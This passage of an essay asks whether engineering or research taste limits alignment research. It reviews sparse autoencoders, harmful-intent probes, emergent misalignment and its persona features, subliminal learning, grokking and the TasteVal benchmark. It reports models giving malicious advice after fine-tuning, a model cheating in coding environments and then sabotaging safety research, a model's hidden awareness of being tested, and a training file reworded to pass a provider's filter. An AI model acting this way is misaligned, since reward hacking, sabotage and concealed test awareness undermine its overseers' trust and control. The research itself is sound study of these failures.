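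The usual solution is to shuffle in two rounds. Each machine first splits its share of the data at random into many small piles. It then collects one pile from every other machine and shuffles what it has received. This lets any token end up anywhere in the final order without any machine holding more than its share of the data.

A second problem was the size of the autoencoder. Early autoencoders ran on a single graphics processor, but later ones had to be divided among many, according to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*. Anthropic does not publish Sonnet's dimensions, but if the activations at each token contained 4,096 numbers, an autoencoder with 33.6 million features would have about 275 billion parameters. At four bytes each, they would take up 1.1 terabytes, while a high-end processor of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory. The engineers had to decide how to split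 the autoencoder across processors and how to pass results between them without leaving most of them idle.

The third problem was finding the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which researchers need to see to interpret it. With up to 300 active features per token, a sample of 10 million tokens yields as many as 3 billion records. Searching the sample again for each feature would be impractical, so the software has to process it once, keeping a running list of the strongest examples for every feature. Templeton and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the examples matched a proposed description.

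Some of these problems were more serious than others. Anthropic could not have trained the largest autoencoder without splitting it. Under the same assumed dimensions, the smallest version's parameters would take up about 34 gigabytes, so a single processor might just have managed to train it with some memory savings. That version contained clear features for tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, which would have been enough to show that the method worked on a commercial model. Shuffling the data poorly would probably have made training less efficient without preventing it. With slow search, researchers could still have examined a random sample of features, but they could hardly have looked through millions to find those related to deception.

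The engineering gets harder as the model under study gets larger. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that 3 billion tokens produce about 33 terabytes of activations from one layer of a very large model, and that collecting them in the simplest way would take more than a year. Goodfire sped this up with software designed to serve a model to many users at once. This software is fast because it constantly merges text from different requests, so engineers have to rewrite parts of it to track which activations belong to which text.

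Even unlimited engineering skill would not have let outsiders repeat Anthropic's experiment, because only Anthropic had access to Sonnet's internals. In *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique of the paper, MIT researcher Stephen Casper praised the experiments but said they fell short of what he had hoped for. A reader of the critique defended Anthropic's priorities with a similar point about outsiders, arguing that independent researchers could do some of the missing tests but could not do the scaling. Another reader, commenting on *Quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*, saw few innovations and thought that the scaling had worked but all the old difficulties remained.

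### Larger and better autoencoders elsewhere

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. Leo Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty for using features with a rule that keeps the few strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the distortion in the numerical example above. They also trained inactive features to reconstruct whatever the active ones had missed. Only 7% of the features ended up dead, which left about 15 million usable ones. That was more than Anthropic had got from an autoencoder twice as large, so the better design saved a lot of computing power.

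But it did not make the reconstruction faithful. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its computing power. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that other autoencoders of the period did similar or greater damage, and complained that most papers reported the loss in a way that hid this. Raising a model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes more computing power the lower it already is.

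Google DeepMind's engineers made the method available to outside researchers. Gemma Scope, released on 31 July 2024, contained more than 400 autoencoders covering every layer of two open models and some layers of a third. Producing it took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 20 petabytes of stored activations. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for the newer Gemma 3 models, required about 110 petabytes of storage. A small research group could now study millions of features without building the infrastructure.

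### A simple probe does better

By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders but wasn't sure how good they were, since nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against. The team therefore tried them on a task that people care about for other reasons. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, published the results in March 2025.

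The task was to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

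Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to do better than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted the familiar prompts well but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones.

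To find out why, the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, they ranked roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, while the ordinary probe got fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. The autoencoder had discarded information that the task required.

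More engineering did not fix this. The original autoencoders had not been trained on the model's chats, so the team trained new ones from scratch on chat data, fine-tuned the old ones, and reset some features to make room for new concepts. These versions all did about equally well, and fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. If poor implementation had been the problem, some of these changes should have helped more.

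The autoencoders did help expose flaws in the data. While checking which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, the researchers found one for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before the main comparison, so the linear probe benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed.

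Smith and colleagues would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone. But other groups had found that autoencoders did poorly at removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and most successes were on rather artificial tasks. The team decided to deprioritise basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It kept them as a tool, which is consistent with the later release of Gemma Scope 2. For anyone continuing the research, it recommended putting much less effort into reducing reconstruction error and more into understanding why autoencoders fail at useful tasks.

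### The defenders' reply

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an autoencoder that separated a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe, because the probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the distinction it has to make. He took the result to show that interpretability in general was little help with this task, and he had seen no strong reason to expect otherwise. He blamed the field for choosing applications badly.

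Marks preferred a test in which people use their understanding of the features. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on their gender. A researcher who can identify the gender features can switch them off, even without data that separates gender from profession. Marks and others had done this successfully, but he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since proved to work well too, which made the task less impressive.

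One of the DeepMind researchers answered that detecting harmful intent is an important task whatever the theory behind it. The researcher would have accepted a small gap, but thought a large one suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts or that the model had no such concept. Marks conceded that anyone who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their mind a good deal, though he had never thought such a list was worth much more than an approximate one.

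The two sides therefore agreed more about the evidence than about what to do about it. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile them, arguing that autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at revealing ones that nobody thought to look for. The question-mark feature is a good example of such a discovery.

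But even discovery may not require an autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal accidental patterns and poor labels in data. They had wanted autoencoders to win, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe being repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they had built a strong baseline. Choosing the right baseline is a matter of experimental taste, and it affected their conclusions more than the quality of the autoencoders did.

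*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later cast doubt on the training measures by testing autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier to separate than these artificial ones, but the 65% that Anthropic reported for Sonnet now looks like weak evidence that its autoencoders had found the concepts Sonnet uses.

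Anthropic's own results with steering were mixed. Steering with one feature reduced several kinds of social bias without much apparent harm to the model's abilities. But some features that seemed to be about gender bias also changed the model's age bias, so Anthropic could not always predict what a feature would do from the texts that activated it.

### Whether the neurons needed untangling

Sparse autoencoders were a response to superposition, and much of their value depends on individual neurons being hard to interpret. The evidence for that seemed strong in 2023. When people tried to interpret neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year used a language model to explain neurons and found only about 1.7% interpretable by its most generous measure.

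Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has since come to think the field misread this evidence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2019, he and Olah found the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, an image-model circuit that appeared to hide a car among dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks the network never read the car back out, and he never saw a second example.

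He also retrained that image model with ordinary improvements to its design, using the same data and number of parameters. In the new model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. On this account, researchers had mistaken the faults of an old design for a general law of neural networks.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job, but other groups have reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will be active.

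Anthropic published its own work on neurons in November 2026, from its fellowship programme. Earlier studies had mostly asked what makes a neuron active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what an active neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

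The practical results are more modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders had the same weakness. The advantage of neurons is that they come with the model, so nobody has to train anything or store petabytes of activations to get them.

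### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Anthropic kept to the more ambitious plan for longer. In March 2025, it used a tool developed from the autoencoder to trace how features influence one another inside a model. One commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* thought the study contained few new concepts and succeeded because of engineering, computing power and laborious manual analysis. Another suggested that the two companies disagreed because DeepMind judged autoencoders by their immediate uses, while Anthropic saw them as a step towards understanding models completely.

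On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also changed course over the previous year. The team had mainly been trying to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, which had proved difficult. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change partly to new demands. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models have misbehaved, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" at the time.

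Some newer tools produce text instead of lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. If the second copy rebuilds it accurately, the description must have carried much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Daniel Ziegler co-wrote the paper, and the method uses reinforcement learning, as his early RLHF work did.

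Autoencoder features had been awkward to use for this kind of audit. Anthropic found that even a short transcript could activate thousands to millions of features, many of them about grammar or word choice. Its engineers had made it possible to find features in a large model, but someone still had to decide which ones mattered.

### How early anyone could have known

Engineering determined whether Anthropic could run its experiment on Sonnet, but the value of the result depended much more on an earlier choice to treat superposition as the main obstacle and a complete list of features as the goal. With ten more engineers in 2023, Anthropic might have had its largest autoencoder some months sooner, but it would still have had no good evidence that the features were more useful than a probe.

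The choice was reasonable at the time, but a smaller test was possible first. Linear probes were already a standard tool, and Smith and colleagues' main comparison needed one layer of a nine-billion-parameter model and about 9,000 prompts. Researchers could have run a similar comparison in 2023 on the small autoencoders that existed then, before the field had put so much work into larger ones. In the backlog example, this would have been a small effort to improve selection before adding capacity.

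A negative result in 2023 might not have convinced many people, because defenders could have replied that larger autoencoders would do better. Weakening that reply required the engineering of Gemma Scope, which also gave other groups good autoencoders to test. Engineering on the method helped researchers find out that it was less useful than they had hoped. The work on neurons would have been harder to do earlier, since it relies on newer models and on AI agents that can examine neurons in bulk.

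Some of the infrastructure should also remain useful now that the goal has changed. Probes and natural-language autoencoders need activations from very large models too, so fast ways of collecting them are still valuable. Teams' work on lowering reconstruction error for its own sake is harder to justify, however well they did it.

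## Alignment findings that needed little engineering

Sparse autoencoders took a large engineering effort, and researchers still dispute its value. Some other well-known alignment findings needed little new engineering. A few people trained an existing model, or a tiny one of their own, on a small amount of data and saw something surprising. These cases are the most direct evidence against the claim that engineering limits the field, although they relied heavily on engineering others had already done.

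### Insecure code and antifreeze muffins

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. In late 2024, Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

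Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed the effect only when the question asked for code, so a team that used it to save money could easily have missed the finding.

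Owain Evans, director of Truthful AI, described the main controls in a 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team replaced the insecure code in the training data with secure code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the code was insecure but the user had asked for flaws, for example for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore seems to come from what the replies imply about the assistant, which secretly puts a trusting user at risk in the original data.

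Betley's *Finding Emergent Misalignment* explains how the team came upon the effect. They had submitted a paper about whether models can describe their own trained behaviour, and wanted to strengthen it with more experiments. One earlier experiment, meant to test whether a model trained on insecure code can identify its code as insecure, had failed because OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file. Betley removed obvious giveaways, such as a variable named "evil_payload", and had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each example looked from 0 to 100. He then searched for the cutoff that kept the most examples while passing the checks.

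While trying out the resulting model, he asked it how aligned it was with human values. He still doesn't know why he asked. It rated itself much lower than the original model had. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. But when they asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

Betley thinks the team was very lucky to find the effect. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, it is very weak. Even with the full dataset, the final wording of the "three thoughts" question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

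The discovery took persistence and some short scripts, but no large-scale engineering. The team showed experimental taste by noticing a strange answer and following it up. Good problem choice doesn't explain the result, since the team had set out to study something else, and the people it later surveyed did not predict what it found.

### Why the misalignment spreads

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text, and the helpful assistant is one more character. An assistant that sabotages code but is otherwise kind would be rare in that text, so fine-tuning may more easily shift the model towards a character that is bad in general. Evans finds this plausible but says that nobody has a full explanation.

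In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence that features inside GPT-4o control emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They took the top 1,000, strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most controlled misalignment. The most powerful seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples also undid the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code.

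Betley's team found the effect through a public service, but this explanation needed a large autoencoder and access to GPT-4o's activations, which outsiders do not have. Other groups have since done similar work on open models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a few directions in the activations that were present before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

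Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This also suggests that the training brings out something already in the model. Other researchers put more weight on the intent that the data implies, or on the training process itself.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that nobody can yet test these explanations against one another, because each group has used different code, data, models and training settings. Reported rates of misalignment also depend on the questions and on the model that judges the answers. The team built a shared benchmark with 3,202 test items and ran it on eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often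 misbehaved in quite different ways. Working out which explanation is right therefore takes much more engineering than finding the effect did.

### Owls hidden in numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues, including Betley, Evans and Sam Marks, reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They filtered out everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on what remained. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time.

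The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model. Evans told 80,000 Hours that a Llama model would not pick up the preference from a GPT model's numbers. If the numbers were associated with owls in some general way, a Llama model should have picked up on that association too.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give a short argument for why the starting point matters. Suppose that the preference for owls moved the teacher's parameters a distance ε in a direction d of length 1, and that training on the numbers moves the student's parameters by s. The squared distance between the two models changes by

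‖s‖² − 2ε(s · d)

If ε is 1 and the student moves 0.2 at an angle of 60 degrees to d, then s · d is 0.1 and the squared distance between student and teacher falls from 1 to 0.84. The student gets closer to the teacher as a whole, including its animal preferences.

This assumes that s points partly along d. In a simplified case, there is a good reason why it should. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in parameters into a change in the model's outputs on the number task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes one small step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference, the step is s = ηεJᵀJd, and so

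s · d = ηε‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The argument fails if the student starts from a different model, because the two models' outputs then differ for reasons unrelated to d.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer between different base models, so the condition is not absolute. Their paper, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also shows how easily a researcher could miss the effect. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. The student chose cats 3% of the time when training could change all of the model's parameters freely, and 87% of the time when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with the strictest setting.

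LoRA restricts how training can change a model. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but a rank-1 adapter changes it by adding the product of one column and one row, which leaves 8,000 numbers to learn. Feng and colleagues suggest that this favours simple changes, and that a preference for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of sequences. With 500,000 different sequences, which are harder to memorise, unrestricted training also transferred the preference strongly.

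### A network small enough to take apart

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is an older case, from interpretability. It studied a network with fewer than a quarter of a million parameters that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but kept getting the others wrong until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly got them right, a delayed jump called grokking.

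The researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle, and gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score that is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One value of k would not be enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the sum exposes the mistake. When the team removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it. They also found that the network had been building this mechanism gradually, well before the jump.

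In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, his original write-up, Nanda says he is proud to have shown that people can reverse-engineer a surprising algorithm from a trained network. He also says he picked an unusually good problem "semi-accidentally". But he thinks people make too much of the algorithm itself, and he told one reader that he would not count the work as significant alignment research. The work is therefore better evidence about what research needs than about what makes AI safer.

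### What the three findings cost

| Finding | Training data | Computing for one run | Authors | What others supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 6,000 coding examples | Not public; OpenAI's machines did the work | 9 | GPT-4o and a fine-tuning service |
| Subliminal learning | About 10,000 number sequences | Probably under an hour on one processor | 8 | A trained base model |
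| Modular addition | 3,830 sums | About 21 minutes on one processor | 5 | Methods for analysing small networks |

The figure for subliminal learning is an estimate based on later experiments by Feng and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model. Two passes through 25,800 examples of roughly 100 tokens each come to about 5 million tokens. Training takes six operations per parameter per token by the 6ND rule, so the total is about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or perhaps 20 minutes on a modern processor. The figure for modular addition comes from 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a repeat of the training that would also run on an ordinary computer in about three hours.

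A full study takes many such runs, but each project probably still needed at most a few thousand lines of code, not the hundreds of thousands that Andy Jones described. The labour involved was also less than the lists of authors suggest. One person ran all the experiments for Feng and colleagues, with AI systems writing code and monitoring the runs.

### Engineering that someone else had done

Most of the engineering is in the last column of the table. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o by uploading a file, and OpenAI's software handled the training of a very large model across many processors. Betley says the service's convenience mattered a lot because it let him try new designs quickly. He also saw a much stronger effect in GPT-4o than in any open model, so a team limited to open models might not have noticed it.

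Free tools now also cover much of the testing. UK AISI's Inspect runs a model through a set of tasks, scores its answers and keeps records, so researchers don't have to write that software for every project. Anthropic's Petri automates more of the work. A researcher describes a situation in plain language, one AI model plays the user and simulates any tools, and another judges how the tested model behaved.

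Nanda relied on other people's expertise rather than their software. In *Interlude*, he presents the project as independent research he did after leaving Anthropic. But the 2023 paper relies heavily on methods he had helped develop there with more than 20 colleagues, including Andy Jones and Catherine Olsson. He writes that the project would never have happened without the mentorship of Anthropic's interpretability team.

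These findings depended on engineering done by others, but a team that can rent or download what it needs may then be limited by something else. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, used published advice on LoRA settings and trained each version of its smaller models five times, but it trained each 70-billion-parameter version only once for lack of computing power.

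### Failed projects and fast ones

Famous findings that needed little engineering are also a selected sample. Suppose researchers run 1,000 projects that need little engineering and 50 that need a lot, and that 1% of the first group and 10% of the second produce a famous result. The list of famous results will then contain ten projects from the first group and five from the second, even though a project in the second group is ten times as likely to succeed. The first group still produces more famous results per unit of effort if each project in the second takes 20 times as much effort, but not if it takes only five times as much.

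Nobody knows how often projects that need little engineering fail, because the failures rarely leave a record. *Activation Oracles* (2025) shows how one might fail. Adam Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on kinds of bad advice known to cause emergent misalignment. Only one model showed a clear effect, at 18%, and mixing ordinary chat into the training data had apparently weakened the result. Someone who had started with one of the other five would have had no clear effect to report.

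But luck probably doesn't fully explain these findings, because some of the same people keep finding such effects. Betley, Sztyber-Betley and Evans worked on both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. Evans's team also discovered by accident that training a model on about 200 outdated bird names can make it behave as if it were the 19th century. Either these researchers are good at noticing oddities, or they run enough experiments to come across many.

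Running many experiments is partly an engineering skill. A program that asked every fine-tuned model the "three thoughts" question 100 times would have had a better than 99% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer, so simple software could have made the discovery depend less on Betley's luck. But someone in 2024 would first have had to think of asking a model trained on code for its views on humanity.

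Speed and judgement were also hard to separate in a dispute over subliminal learning. One group compared LoRA settings at a single learning rate and concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each setting, the pattern behind this conclusion disappeared. They needed to run many experiments, but they also had to suspect that the original comparison was unfair.

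### What is left of the counterexample

The three cases still show that a team can find something important about how models learn without doing large-scale engineering of its own. A small group that can fine-tune good models would probably gain more from another person who asks odd questions and follows up the answers than from another infrastructure engineer.

These findings are much weaker evidence about whether such effects matter in practice. The insecure-code experiment was contrived, as Evans acknowledges. Anthropic ran a more realistic version, in which it used its standard methods for training Claude to write code and gave the model environments where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, became more broadly misaligned, and tried to sabotage safety research when the team had it work on a real codebase. Few small groups could have run that test, because it depended on a company's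 own training systems.

These cases don't rule out a field-wide shortage of engineers who build shared tools, which could exist even if no single small group would gain much from hiring one. A tool that saved 100 research groups two weeks of work each per year would free about four person-years annually.

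## Tests that measure research taste apart from coding

In most cases so far, the people who had the ideas also ran the experiments, so nobody can say how much their judgement contributed. A test can isolate judgement by giving everyone the same programmer, or by asking people to assess research without doing any programming. Researchers have built several such tests since late 2025, mainly to see whether AI systems have research taste. Some of these tests also measured people, which makes them relevant to hiring.

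*TastyBench*, a benchmark from December 2025, divides taste into strategic taste, which is skill at choosing a goal, and tactical taste, which is skill at choosing how to reach it. These correspond closely to problem choice and experimental taste. The best evidence comes from *TasteVal* and is about experimental taste.

### One programmer for everyone

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development. They keep the problems secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they have published an example they decided not to use. In it, the participant has to choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in each language. The pool contains about 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million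 of Zulu, but every language counts equally. Giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating all of its text more than four times, and the participant would need to run an experiment to find out whether that is better than giving it a smaller share.

The participant, who may be a person or a model, describes each experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. One automatic monitor rejects instructions that contain code or that leave research decisions to the coding agent. Another checks that the agent's reports contain no advice. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, and the final score comes from data that the participant never sees.

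Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. They paid each expert to read about the topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The 20 models had six attempts at each problem.

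### Working out the multiplier

Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, s:

multiplier = (processor-hours the expert needed to reach s) / (processor-hours the model needed to reach s)

The attempt that finished lower counts as having needed its whole budget. Suppose a model passes the expert's final score after 16 hours on one problem, which gives a multiplier of 40/16, or 2.5. On another problem, the model finishes with a score the expert reached after 10 hours, which gives 10/40, or 0.25. The geometric mean is √(2.5 × 0.25), or about 0.79, so overall the model has somewhat less experimental taste than the expert. An ordinary average would give about 1.4 and make the model look better than the expert, although it fell behind by more on one problem than it got ahead on the other.

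This comparison does not measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into expert units using other models that can be compared with both Opus 5.0 and the expert. This makes the figures for the newest models partly indirect, and the conversion rate varied up to ninefold between problems.

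### How the models compared with the experts

| Participant | Multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each problem | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

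(A final score of 0 means no better than a deliberately weak solution, and 1 means as good as the best expert.)

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 clearly outperforms the experts. The comparison puts the models at a considerable disadvantage, because it compares their average attempt with the best human attempt.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. The trends can differ this much because progress on each problem gets harder, so a small lead in score can represent a large saving in time. Taken literally, a multiplier of 2.3 means matching the expert's final score after about 17 hours. With the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 scored only 14% higher than the expert. A team that cares about the quality of the final result therefore gains much less than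 the multiplier suggests.

All the models used the same coding agent, so the 85-fold difference between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 reflects judgement about experiments. Hiding the code from the participant doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. When Opus 4.8 both chose the experiments and wrote the code, its multiplier was 0.80, not clearly different from the 0.84 it got with the coding agent.

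For hiring, the differences among people matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn report large variance in the experts' performance but give no figure for it. They also did not test how the same participant would do with better and worse programmers. TasteVal therefore shows that judgement matters when everyone has the same engineering help, but not whether better judgement would add more than better engineering.

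### Optimisation or taste

One objection is that TasteVal measures optimisation. A participant with a clear score and quick feedback can do well by adjusting settings and combining known methods, but research taste usually means something more original.

Jaffe and Sherburn's own analysis partly supports this. They had an AI model with web access classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some followed an existing recipe, others combined published methods, and a few changed the structure of a published method. None contained a new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The experts' submissions didn't either, with 20% following a recipe, 72% combining methods and 8% modifying one. Either these problems don't reward invention or 40 processor-hours is too little for it. Much good alignment research also combines existing methods, as InstructGPT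 did, so the objection limits what TasteVal can show but doesn't make it irrelevant.

The clear score is a bigger limitation, since alignment researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, as they did with sparse autoencoders. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems that hid the scoring method from the model. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance. The experts had not attempted the harder versions, so the lower multipliers probably understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

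The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. These habits do little harm when a reliable score arrives after every experiment, but they could do more in safety research, where a lucky result may go unchallenged for months.

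Experimental taste also includes knowing roughly what an experiment will show, since a researcher who can predict the result may not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and making the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

Experimental taste is therefore measurable on problems with a clear score, and it is becoming cheap. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Organisations can also get more of it by paying for more reasoning. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest effort setting to 1.29 at its highest. An employer whose problems resemble these has little reason to hire someone for experimental taste alone. The case for hiring is stronger where researchers have to decide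 what to measure and whether to believe the result.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

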